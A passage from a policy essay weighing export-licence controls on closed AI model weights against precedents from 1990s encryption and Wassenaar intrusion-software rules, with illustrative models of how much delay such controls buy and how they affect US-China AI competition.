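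The economic effect of the controls is also disputed. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits the government's acceptance of strong encryption with setting the stage for the growth of the internet economy in the early 2000s. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued over the controls, points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. If he is right, the controls did less economic damage than their critics usually claim. But American shops and their domestic customers could already use strong encryption by then, so the boom is little evidence of how much weak encryption harmed people elsewhere.

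### Bernstein's lawsuit and code as speech

Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into an output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system. Its source code, the human-readable form of the program, filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in February 1995.

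The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It reasoned that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security or foreign policy grounds. They had no deadline once an application went to the president, and an applicant couldn't ask a court to review a refusal.

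The majority kept its ruling narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," it wrote, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, not for any ideas it expresses, and that exporting it was more like supplying a tool than speaking.

The ruling has no legal force today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his code. Bernstein continued his lawsuit over the new rules and lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, although *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning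 Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) says the government settled.

Other courts reached mixed results. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, but said national security might outweigh that protection. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. A federal district court in Washington had earlier upheld the State Department's refusal to let another plaintiff, Karn, export encryption code on a disk. The department had allowed export of the same code in a book. In 2001, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

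The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, concludes from these cases that "code is speech". Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues nearly the opposite, that the government's power to control the export of intangible code was settled in the 1990s. The second reading fits the outcomes better, because Commerce kept some encryption controls and no surviving judgment struck them down. But the courts made it harder for the government to claim that source code gets no protection just because a computer can use it.

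### Whether the argument covers weights

Weights are much harder to defend as speech than Snuffle was. Rozenshtein argues that people don't use weights to exchange ideas, and that even an expert can't understand a list of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with a computer. On this view, weights are closer to object code, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected as speech. Weights could also be defended as a kind of scientific data, which people can't easily read either, but Rozenshtein answers that the main use of weights is to make a machine do something.

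An article in Lawfare takes the other side, arguing that large language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, so restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. No court has ruled on the question for export controls, and the Legion lawsuit over the June 2026 directive ended too soon for a ruling.

A free speech challenge to export controls would be especially weak for closed weights, because a developer that sends them secretly to a customer wants almost nobody to see them, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his work. The diffusion rule also exempted published weights, and the exclusion for published software broadly reflects First Amendment values, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A licence requirement for open weights would be easier to challenge.

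Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights may also violate users' rights if they stop people from using a model, much as a ban on a video game would. This makes the June 2026 directive more vulnerable to legal challenge than the diffusion rule, which did not restrict API access. EFF objected that the directive limited access to tools people need for free expression, and that officials had imposed it without clear and fair standards. The Ninth Circuit raised the same objection about discretion in 1999, but it only helps a plaintiff who has first shown that speech is involved.

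### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on common export control lists, which each member applies through its own law. In 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, they wanted to make it harder for companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to sell surveillance tools to repressive governments.

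The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then do something such as extract data. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) quote this definition and argue that the arrangement's terms put security research at risk. Its members controlled software for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The exclusion was meant to spare researchers, but Just Security questioned whether a security auditor could distinguish her hidden test program from the tool that installs it.

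BIS received many objections when it proposed adopting the control in May 2015. *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes one scenario commenters raised, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product but can't immediately tell the company about it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US government on changing the control, called its aim "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. She warned, however, that the control would stop defenders from exchanging information they needed to analyse malware.

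The United States renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members and, in December 2017, won exemptions for security research and information sharing, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2017). The changes also protected efforts to take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, according to Grooten's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

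Some evidence suggests that the control affected sellers. The Internet Governance Project reported that VUPEN, a French company that sold ways of exploiting software flaws, said it would exclude customers in certain countries. Many people also believed VUPEN was considering a move to a country outside the arrangement, which would have changed where the sales came from without necessarily reducing them. One seller's announcement also doesn't show that any repressive government had to do without such tools.

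BIS avoided much of this vagueness in ECCN 4E091 by counting training operations, although the entry's exclusions were less clear. Like earlier controls, the June 2026 directive harmed defenders, because Anthropic's security partners lost access to Mythos 5.

### How closed weights compare

| Feature | Encryption software, 1990s | Intrusion software, 2013 | Closed frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
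| Holders | Nearly 1,000 makers and distributors worldwide | Specialist sellers and many researchers | A small number of developers |
| Secrecy | Many strong algorithms were public | Mixed; researchers publish some methods, sellers hide others | Developers keep the file secret |
| Making a substitute | A skilled programmer could write one | Needs expertise and an unpatched flaw | Thousands of chips for months to train from scratch, less to catch up later |
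| Hardware to use it | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | About a dozen H100s for a model with 400 billion weights |
| Allied controls | Shared in part, with a large gap until December 1998 | Agreed by Wassenaar members | No shared control behind the 2025 rule |

Weights look easier to control on most of these measures. A frontier model's weights are too large to print in a textbook and type back in. As long as the developer keeps the file secure, a foreign rival has to spend heavily on a substitute, whereas strong encryption was already on sale in dozens of countries. Open-weight models reduce this advantage, but they become outdated quickly, while a strong cipher could stay useful for decades.

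The goal of the encryption controls was also easier to achieve in one respect. They could help the NSA even if spies and terrorists found stronger encryption, because millions of ordinary users would still rely on weak products. A control on weights is mainly meant to stop hostile states and terrorist groups, which have the most reason to evade it. Keeping a frontier model from ordinary foreign companies does little good if those groups get a copy.

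Commercial pressure against export controls may matter less for model weights than it did for encryption. Microsoft and Netscape wanted to ship strong encryption to customers everywhere, so the licence requirement cost them sales. Developers of closed models mostly want to keep their weights private and sell access to the models' outputs, so they have less reason to fight a licence requirement for exporting weights.

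Allied cooperation was a weak point of encryption controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length until December 1998, when members agreed on a 64-bit limit. The United States loosened its controls 13 months later. BIS tried to apply its controls on model weights to foreign developers through the foreign direct product rule instead of a shared agreement.

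## How much delay could a control on weights buy?

Like the encryption controls of the 1990s, a licence requirement for closed model weights could only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The delay would probably be a few days while open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, and perhaps two months if they trailed by two years. These estimates assume that an adversary gets a capability by whichever route is fastest, so a control helps only if it slows that route. The inputs are illustrative because there is no reliable public figure for how often frontier weights are stolen.

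### What would happen without a licence

Even without a licence requirement, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their best weights private and store most copies in data centres they chose. A licence therefore mainly affects which foreign sites hold a copy and how well they guard it, and so how easily someone could steal a copy.

A control on weights could gain more time when a company sells weights for customers to run on their own machines. If a licence requirement blocks a transfer that would have leaked at once, it delays the spread of the model's capabilities until open-weight models catch up, a delay of, say, six months. If only one closed model in a hundred would have leaked this way, the average delay is under two days. If a company ships weights to many customers and half its models would have leaked, the average is three months. A licence requirement could therefore matter a good deal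 for such a company, but very little for Anthropic.

### The fastest-route calculation

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a new and dangerous capability. Exactly L months later, an open-weight model matches it, and any adversary can use the open model from then on. Until then, an adversary can get the capability only by stealing the weights. Theft happens at a constant rate of h per month, and a thief can use the stolen model immediately.

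The chance that nobody has stolen the weights after t months is e^(−ht). The expected time until the capability spreads is the area under that curve up to the open release:

E = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

If the theft rate is 2 per cent a month, the chance of theft within a year is about 21 per cent. With a lag of six months, the expected time to spread is 5.65 months. If a licence halves the rate to 1 per cent, the time rises to 5.82 months, a gain of about five days. With a lag of 24 months, the same change raises the time from 19.1 to 21.3 months, a gain of about ten weeks.

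With a six-month lag, the gain is small because the open release usually comes before any theft. At a theft rate of 2 per cent a month, the chance that someone steals the weights before the open release is only 11 per cent. Halving the rate lowers that to 6 per cent, so the licence keeps about one model in 18 contained for roughly three extra months and makes no difference to the rest. Even perfect security would add only about ten days on average.

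When hL is small, the formula is close to L − hL²/2, so cutting the theft rate by Δh adds about Δh × L²/2 months of delay. Doubling the lag therefore roughly quadruples the delay gained from the same cut. A government that wants a control on weights to matter would do well to lengthen the lag, for example by limiting chips.

Halving the whole theft rate is a generous assumption, because an export licence doesn't cover servers in the United States. If a quarter of the risk lies at foreign sites and the licence halves only that part, h falls from 2 to 1.75 per cent. With a six-month lag, this adds just over a day of delay.

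Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Evaluators such as UK AISI count the lag from a model's release, but a thief can take the weights while the developer is still testing the model. Two months of private testing would extend the period in which theft matters to eight months and raise the gain from five days to nine. Thieves would also have most reason to target a model with a long lead, so the rate of theft is likely to be highest for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

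### Distillation and independent development

The formula overstates the delay if the adversary has another way to get the capability. Suppose distillation lets a rival developer match the model after four months, and that developer shares its copy with the adversary. Four then replaces six in the formula. If the date is uncertain, the other routes can be given a monthly rate of their own, d:

E = (1 − e^(−(h + d)L)) / (h + d)

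| Open-weight lag | Other routes | Theft at 2% a month | Theft at 1% a month | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 5.65 months | 5.82 months | 5 days |
| 6 months | A rival shares an equal model after 4 months | 3.84 months | 3.92 months | 2 days |
| 24 months | None | 19.1 months | 21.3 months | 10 weeks |
| 24 months | A rate of 10% a month | 7.87 months | 8.44 months | 2.5 weeks |

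Most of the benefit of a long lag disappears in the last row, because the adversary would usually get the capability from someone else even if a government protected one company's weights very well.

Independent development was fast in 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. By July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had overtaken it on the ExploitBench test. OpenAI also keeps its weights private, so this did not by itself give an adversary anything. But it created a second set of weights worth stealing, and Commerce's June order had covered only Anthropic's models.

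The right value for L depends on the capability. UK AISI measured lags of four to seven months in cyber skills, but Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits. A control on weights would delay the spread of that skill for longer. Dennison also said the largest differences in Semgrep's own tests came from the software around a model, which narrows down the code and points the model at likely weak spots. Improving that software can get more out of weights that are already public, so a capability may spread before any new open model comes out. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that UK AISI had not tuned the open models for its tests and thought it might slightly underestimate them.

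### What to do with the delay

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose power grid operators need eight months to secure their systems, but a dangerous capability spreads after six, leaving them exposed for two months. Five more days of delay would shorten that exposure by five days if the operators are securing their systems, but would only postpone an attack by five days if they are doing nothing.

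In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that policy should centre on this delay. She distinguishes two goals. A government may want to know what the most advanced models can do at any given time, which it can learn by following the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Or it may want to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, out of the wrong hands. The second goal gets harder each year because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls.

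Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss people. She concludes that trying to withhold a fixed ability indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

Instead she proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when bad actors can get it. During that time, a government could help infrastructure operators rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery after an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation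 in much the same way, as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. It adds that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI.

Toner still supports limited efforts to delay the spread, including the current practice of keeping new models private while open ones catch up. A six-month buffer would also become twelve months if testers could reliably foresee an ability six months before a model had it. Halving the theft rate in the example adds five days. On those numbers, better forecasting adds far more time than a licence, although forecasts are useful only if someone acts on them.

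She admits that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly, especially if several new threats arrive together. Biology is a hard case even if AI advances more slowly, because building vaccine capacity can take years. A buffer of months would be too short, and the few days or weeks gained from a licence would not make up the difference.

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, emphasises defence even more. It argues that the main challenge is shifting from denying adversaries computing power to hardening and monitoring deployed systems. It seems right about where most of the work lies, but hardening takes time, so anyone who favours it has a reason to want the lag to last.

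### Why leaders can stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability spreads without the leaders losing their lead. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h the computing it buys, and f_a the performance that this computing yields. Then:

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move on to something new (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, by which time leading developers had moved on from that level of accuracy.

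A large developer is usually the first to reach a dangerous ability, and by the time others have it, the leader has a better model to use for defence. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next leading models exceeded that trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its followers can.

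The lead helps less when performance approaches a ceiling, because followers catch up, though a leader with more chips can still run more copies. It also helps less where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that a much better protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a fairly good one. They say governments may have to limit the spread of such abilities. Small specialised models make this difficult. The protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the diffusion rule's threshold.

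### Whether defenders used their head start in 2026

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying it wanted defenders to have a "durable advantage" before such abilities spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

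Fixing flaws elsewhere was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Finders customarily keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can fix it, and many of the reports were still within that period in May.

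The period had passed for many of them by November, but few more had been fixed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among 5,276 valid entries in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the valid entries and under 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 flaws Anthropic claimed to have found. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, but the ledger recorded only 15 new fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

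Garrity's count is probably too low for the project as a whole. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws, so the ledger evidently omits many of the fixes partners made to their own products. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. Still, both counts suggest that Anthropic's partners used the head start well on code they controlled, while volunteers could not keep up.

The wider record is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That is more than four times the previous pace, an increase Hackaday credits to AI tools. But many defenders used models anyone could buy, so early access explains only part of the increase. For example, Anthropic says business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus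 4.7, a public model.

Few of the flaws that AI helped to find had been used in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent, which is roughly the rate for all flaws. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 Glasswing findings with published entries in the standard public catalogue. Defenders may have fixed the other 125 before attackers could use them, or attackers may have had no use for them.

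A published patch can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found a criminal server that compared the code of web applications before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved. Defenders therefore need enough time for developers to write a fix and for customers to install it. Analysts counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 8 in 2025, so attackers were getting faster too.

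Commerce's June order worked against this use of the delay because it left Anthropic's security partners without Mythos 5 for two weeks. That is nearly three times the five days gained by halving theft in the example.

### States and small groups

A state has more ways than a criminal gang to get a capability. It can order its intelligence service to steal the weights, and it may have developers with enough chips to train a comparable model. It also needn't wait for those developers to publish their model. Suppose a state has a 4 per cent chance each month of stealing a model, and its own companies will match it in five months. The expected delay is 4.5 months, and halving the chance of theft adds about a week.

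Small groups rarely have the skill to steal weights from a frontier developer. If a group has a 0.1 per cent chance of theft each month and open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, halving that chance delays the group by less than seven hours on average. When the group gets the capability depends almost entirely on the date of the open release, which a licence for closed weights doesn't change. A licence could still help indirectly by preventing a leak that puts the weights on a public forum.

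Small groups don't always wait for open weights. The criminal server that Google's analysts found used both frontier models and models running locally. Help Net Security reports that other criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to AI models, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Stolen accounts let them avoid that cost without copying any weights. Against these groups, developers' checks on accounts probably matter more than export licences.

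State-linked groups use closed models in the same way. One espionage group that Google connects to China asked Claude, Gemini or Codex to write attack scripts and bait emails, and another tried to build an automated attack framework with Gemini. Google disabled the second group's accounts. It could not have cut off a group that held the weights itself, so a state has a reason to steal a model even when it can already use one through an API.

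The delay also protects better against small groups than against states. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap between defenders' and attackers' models is widest when the attacker is an individual, while an authoritarian state can train models much closer to the frontier. A hospital that spends six months fixing its systems with a leading model may be fairly safe from a gang that later downloads a weaker one. It is less protected against a state that has a model nearly as good, a large budget and people to look for flaws the hospital missed.

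When the rival is a state, officials may care less about withholding one fixed ability than about how close that state is to the most advanced models. Toner thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting how close it gets, because frontier training may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

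## Do controls on weights slow the race or speed it up?

A licence requirement for closed weights probably changes the pace of the AI race very little, because the leading developers already keep their weights private and their closest rivals are other American companies. Chip controls matter much more, and nearly all the evidence about how rivals respond to American restrictions comes from them. They seem to have held Chinese developers back, but they have also given China more reason to make its own chips.

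### The case for a protected lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give American companies a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, an American company could spend six months testing a model and still release it well before any Chinese equivalent.

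In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted limits on China's chips and better protection against model theft. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

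Protecting weights fits this argument, because their theft could end the lead at once. But Anthropic's case for export controls has mostly been about chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also gains commercially when Chinese competitors fall behind, and it objected when Commerce applied export controls to its own models.

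There is little evidence that companies use a lead to work on safety. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but that doesn't show what American companies do with a lead. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is better evidence, since the company was ahead at the time.

### How much rivals gain by following

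A follower saves money and time by copying what has already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American developers and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. By that estimate, following cuts their lag by about seven months.

This suggests that caution would set American companies back less than it first seems. If they hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers also wait six months longer for a new model to learn from, so the gap between them may hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would erase it. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

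A weights licence cannot affect much of that seven-month benefit. ChinaTalk's account of drafting includes stolen weights, but also distillation, methods that American companies have already proved, training materials bought from the same suppliers, and ideas picked up from blog posts and parties in San Francisco.

### Competitors at home

An export licence does not slow competition between American companies. OpenAI overtook Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of cyberattack skills within about three months, and ChinaTalk thinks China is roughly twice as far behind. Anthropic therefore has more reason to worry about OpenAI's next release than about DeepSeek's when it decides how long to test a new model. Even in the 2028 that Anthropic hopes for, several American developers still compete at the frontier.

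Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". He would first have outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Unlike an export licence, these measures would act on the competition that most affects American developers.

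A company-specific order could even sharpen that competition. The June 2026 directive gave Anthropic's rivals 18 days in which to win over its customers.

### Keeping weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to protect weights that doesn't depend on staying ahead of China. It proposes that the major powers keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure their weights, and safeguards would stop customers from misusing public models.

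Hendrycks and colleagues argue for nonproliferation because attackers have the advantage in some fields. Developing a cure for an engineered pathogen takes much longer than releasing the pathogen, and power and water companies may run unpatched software for years. They accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but say it gives governments time to prepare.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure weights against a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme focus, and American companies would have to do without many of their best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of these companies. Those researchers might then strengthen competitors abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish weights for ideological reasons.

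Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to restrain rival states. Under it, a state that seems close to dominating through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, probably by cyberattack and in an extreme case by striking its data centres. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage. Nobody has tested either prediction, but if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a two-year lead could provoke sabotage instead of giving developers time for safety work.

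Their reasoning supports the diffusion rule's security conditions better than its list of favoured countries. The main concern with a Brazilian cloud company should be whether it can protect the weights from theft, since it is neither a terrorist group nor a rival superpower.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. When μ is high, differences in capability matter more than skimping on safety.

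The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

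s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be safer the further ahead it is. Let Δ be its lead in capability over the second team. The leader chooses the safety level at which the second team no longer gains by taking more risk to compete:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the probability of disaster with two teams.

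| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. When enmity between teams is low, however, they may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

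Under the formula for the leader's safety, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If an export control extends the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.67. But if the control also angers the rival enough to raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44. The control makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology and merging projects, which export controls make harder.

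In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites the model to question whether a large American lead is safer. But the passage he quotes is about how adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. When everyone's capability is known, a larger lead does make the leader safer, as Anthropic would expect. However, Δ is the lead over the *second* team, so if that team is OpenAI, holding back a Chinese company leaves Δ unchanged.

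The model can't show what a weights control would do, because its teams cannot steal or copy anything and their capabilities never change. It also has only one winner and treats all teams as equally hostile to each other. Disaster comes only from the winner's lack of precautions, so the model leaves out the risk of a terrorist using a stolen copy. Its result about information doesn't help much either, because a licence keeps the weights from spreading but rivals can still read the developer's published test scores.

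### Evidence that controls spur self-reliance

Ding argues that chip controls may speed up China's development of advanced chips and move supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. Chinese industry has become more independent. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces links between patents and scientific papers, and finds that by 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to connect to Chinese science than to any other country's. It concludes that restrictions on exporting scientific knowledge are losing their effect. But controls may not have caused this shift, since decades of investment in research could have produced it too.

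Hardware provides more direct evidence. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers are catching up with the leaders and that Huawei is producing AI chips, though these are still weaker than Nvidia's best. It predicts that controls will raise China's costs for a while but finds little historical reason to think the resulting gap will last.

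Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Huawei could therefore increase its output and still fall further behind. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

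Both sides could be right, because controls may speed up China's chip industry without letting it catch up soon. Ding thinks the policy then depends heavily on timing. If AI transforms national power within two years, a temporary shortage of chips in China could be decisive. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own supply, and the United States loses its influence over China's access to chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a game-theoretic model with a similar trade-off, in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and lax ones let the rival evade them. Officials can't tell from the model whether current controls are too strict or too lax.

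A shortage of chips also encourages developers to use them more efficiently. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI競局新角力／AI賽道分歧 美重創新 陸拚普及* (UDN), chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards smaller and more efficient models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that limited hardware had forced Chinese teams to optimise whole systems. Anthropic argues that developers also need computing power to find better methods, because they have to run many experiments.

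Another worry is that lost sales leave American chip companies with less money for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research on both sides, including a CSIS report that raises this concern and a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

A licence for closed weights would give China a much weaker reason to become self-reliant. Chinese companies couldn't buy the weights of Anthropic's best models anyway, so the licence would take nothing from them. Losing access to a model they already use matters more, but Anthropic had already banned Chinese-owned companies itself in September 2025, as Chhabra told the Senate.

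### Open releases, theft and nervous customers

A control might also push Chinese developers to publish more weights and win the customers that the control shuts out. They already had good reasons to publish. UDN reports that they offer models free, with government support, to speed up adoption. Tsai said that open models appeal to users because the models cost less and let users keep their data.

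Price also attracts customers, and it alone could lead a company in Jakarta to choose DeepSeek. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release, even though the chip controls remain in place. This is evidence against any simple rule that controls lead to more open models.

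Chip controls probably make theft and distillation more valuable, because both let a developer get more capability from the chips it has. Anthropic describes distillation and getting access to chips despite the controls as the two ways Chinese companies have stayed close. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A government that stops chip smuggling should expect more attempts to copy or steal models. A licence requirement for weights has less of this effect, because it would push a buyer towards theft only if the developer would otherwise have sold the weights.

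Foreign customers may respond to the mere possibility of being cut off. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the diffusion rule, though later dropped, showed other nations that the United States was willing and able to control access to computing power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the US for relying on unilateral controls that reach beyond American territory. Macron's complaint about the June directive shows that allies share the concern.

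### Sharing the control with allies

If only the United States requires a licence, a buyer can turn to a developer in another country. BIS tried to close this gap with its foreign direct product rule for weights. No allied government is publicly known to have adopted a matching control. An ally with its own AI companies has some reason not to adopt one, because a licence requirement could reduce their sales, and part of their appeal is that they can supply customers without US permission.

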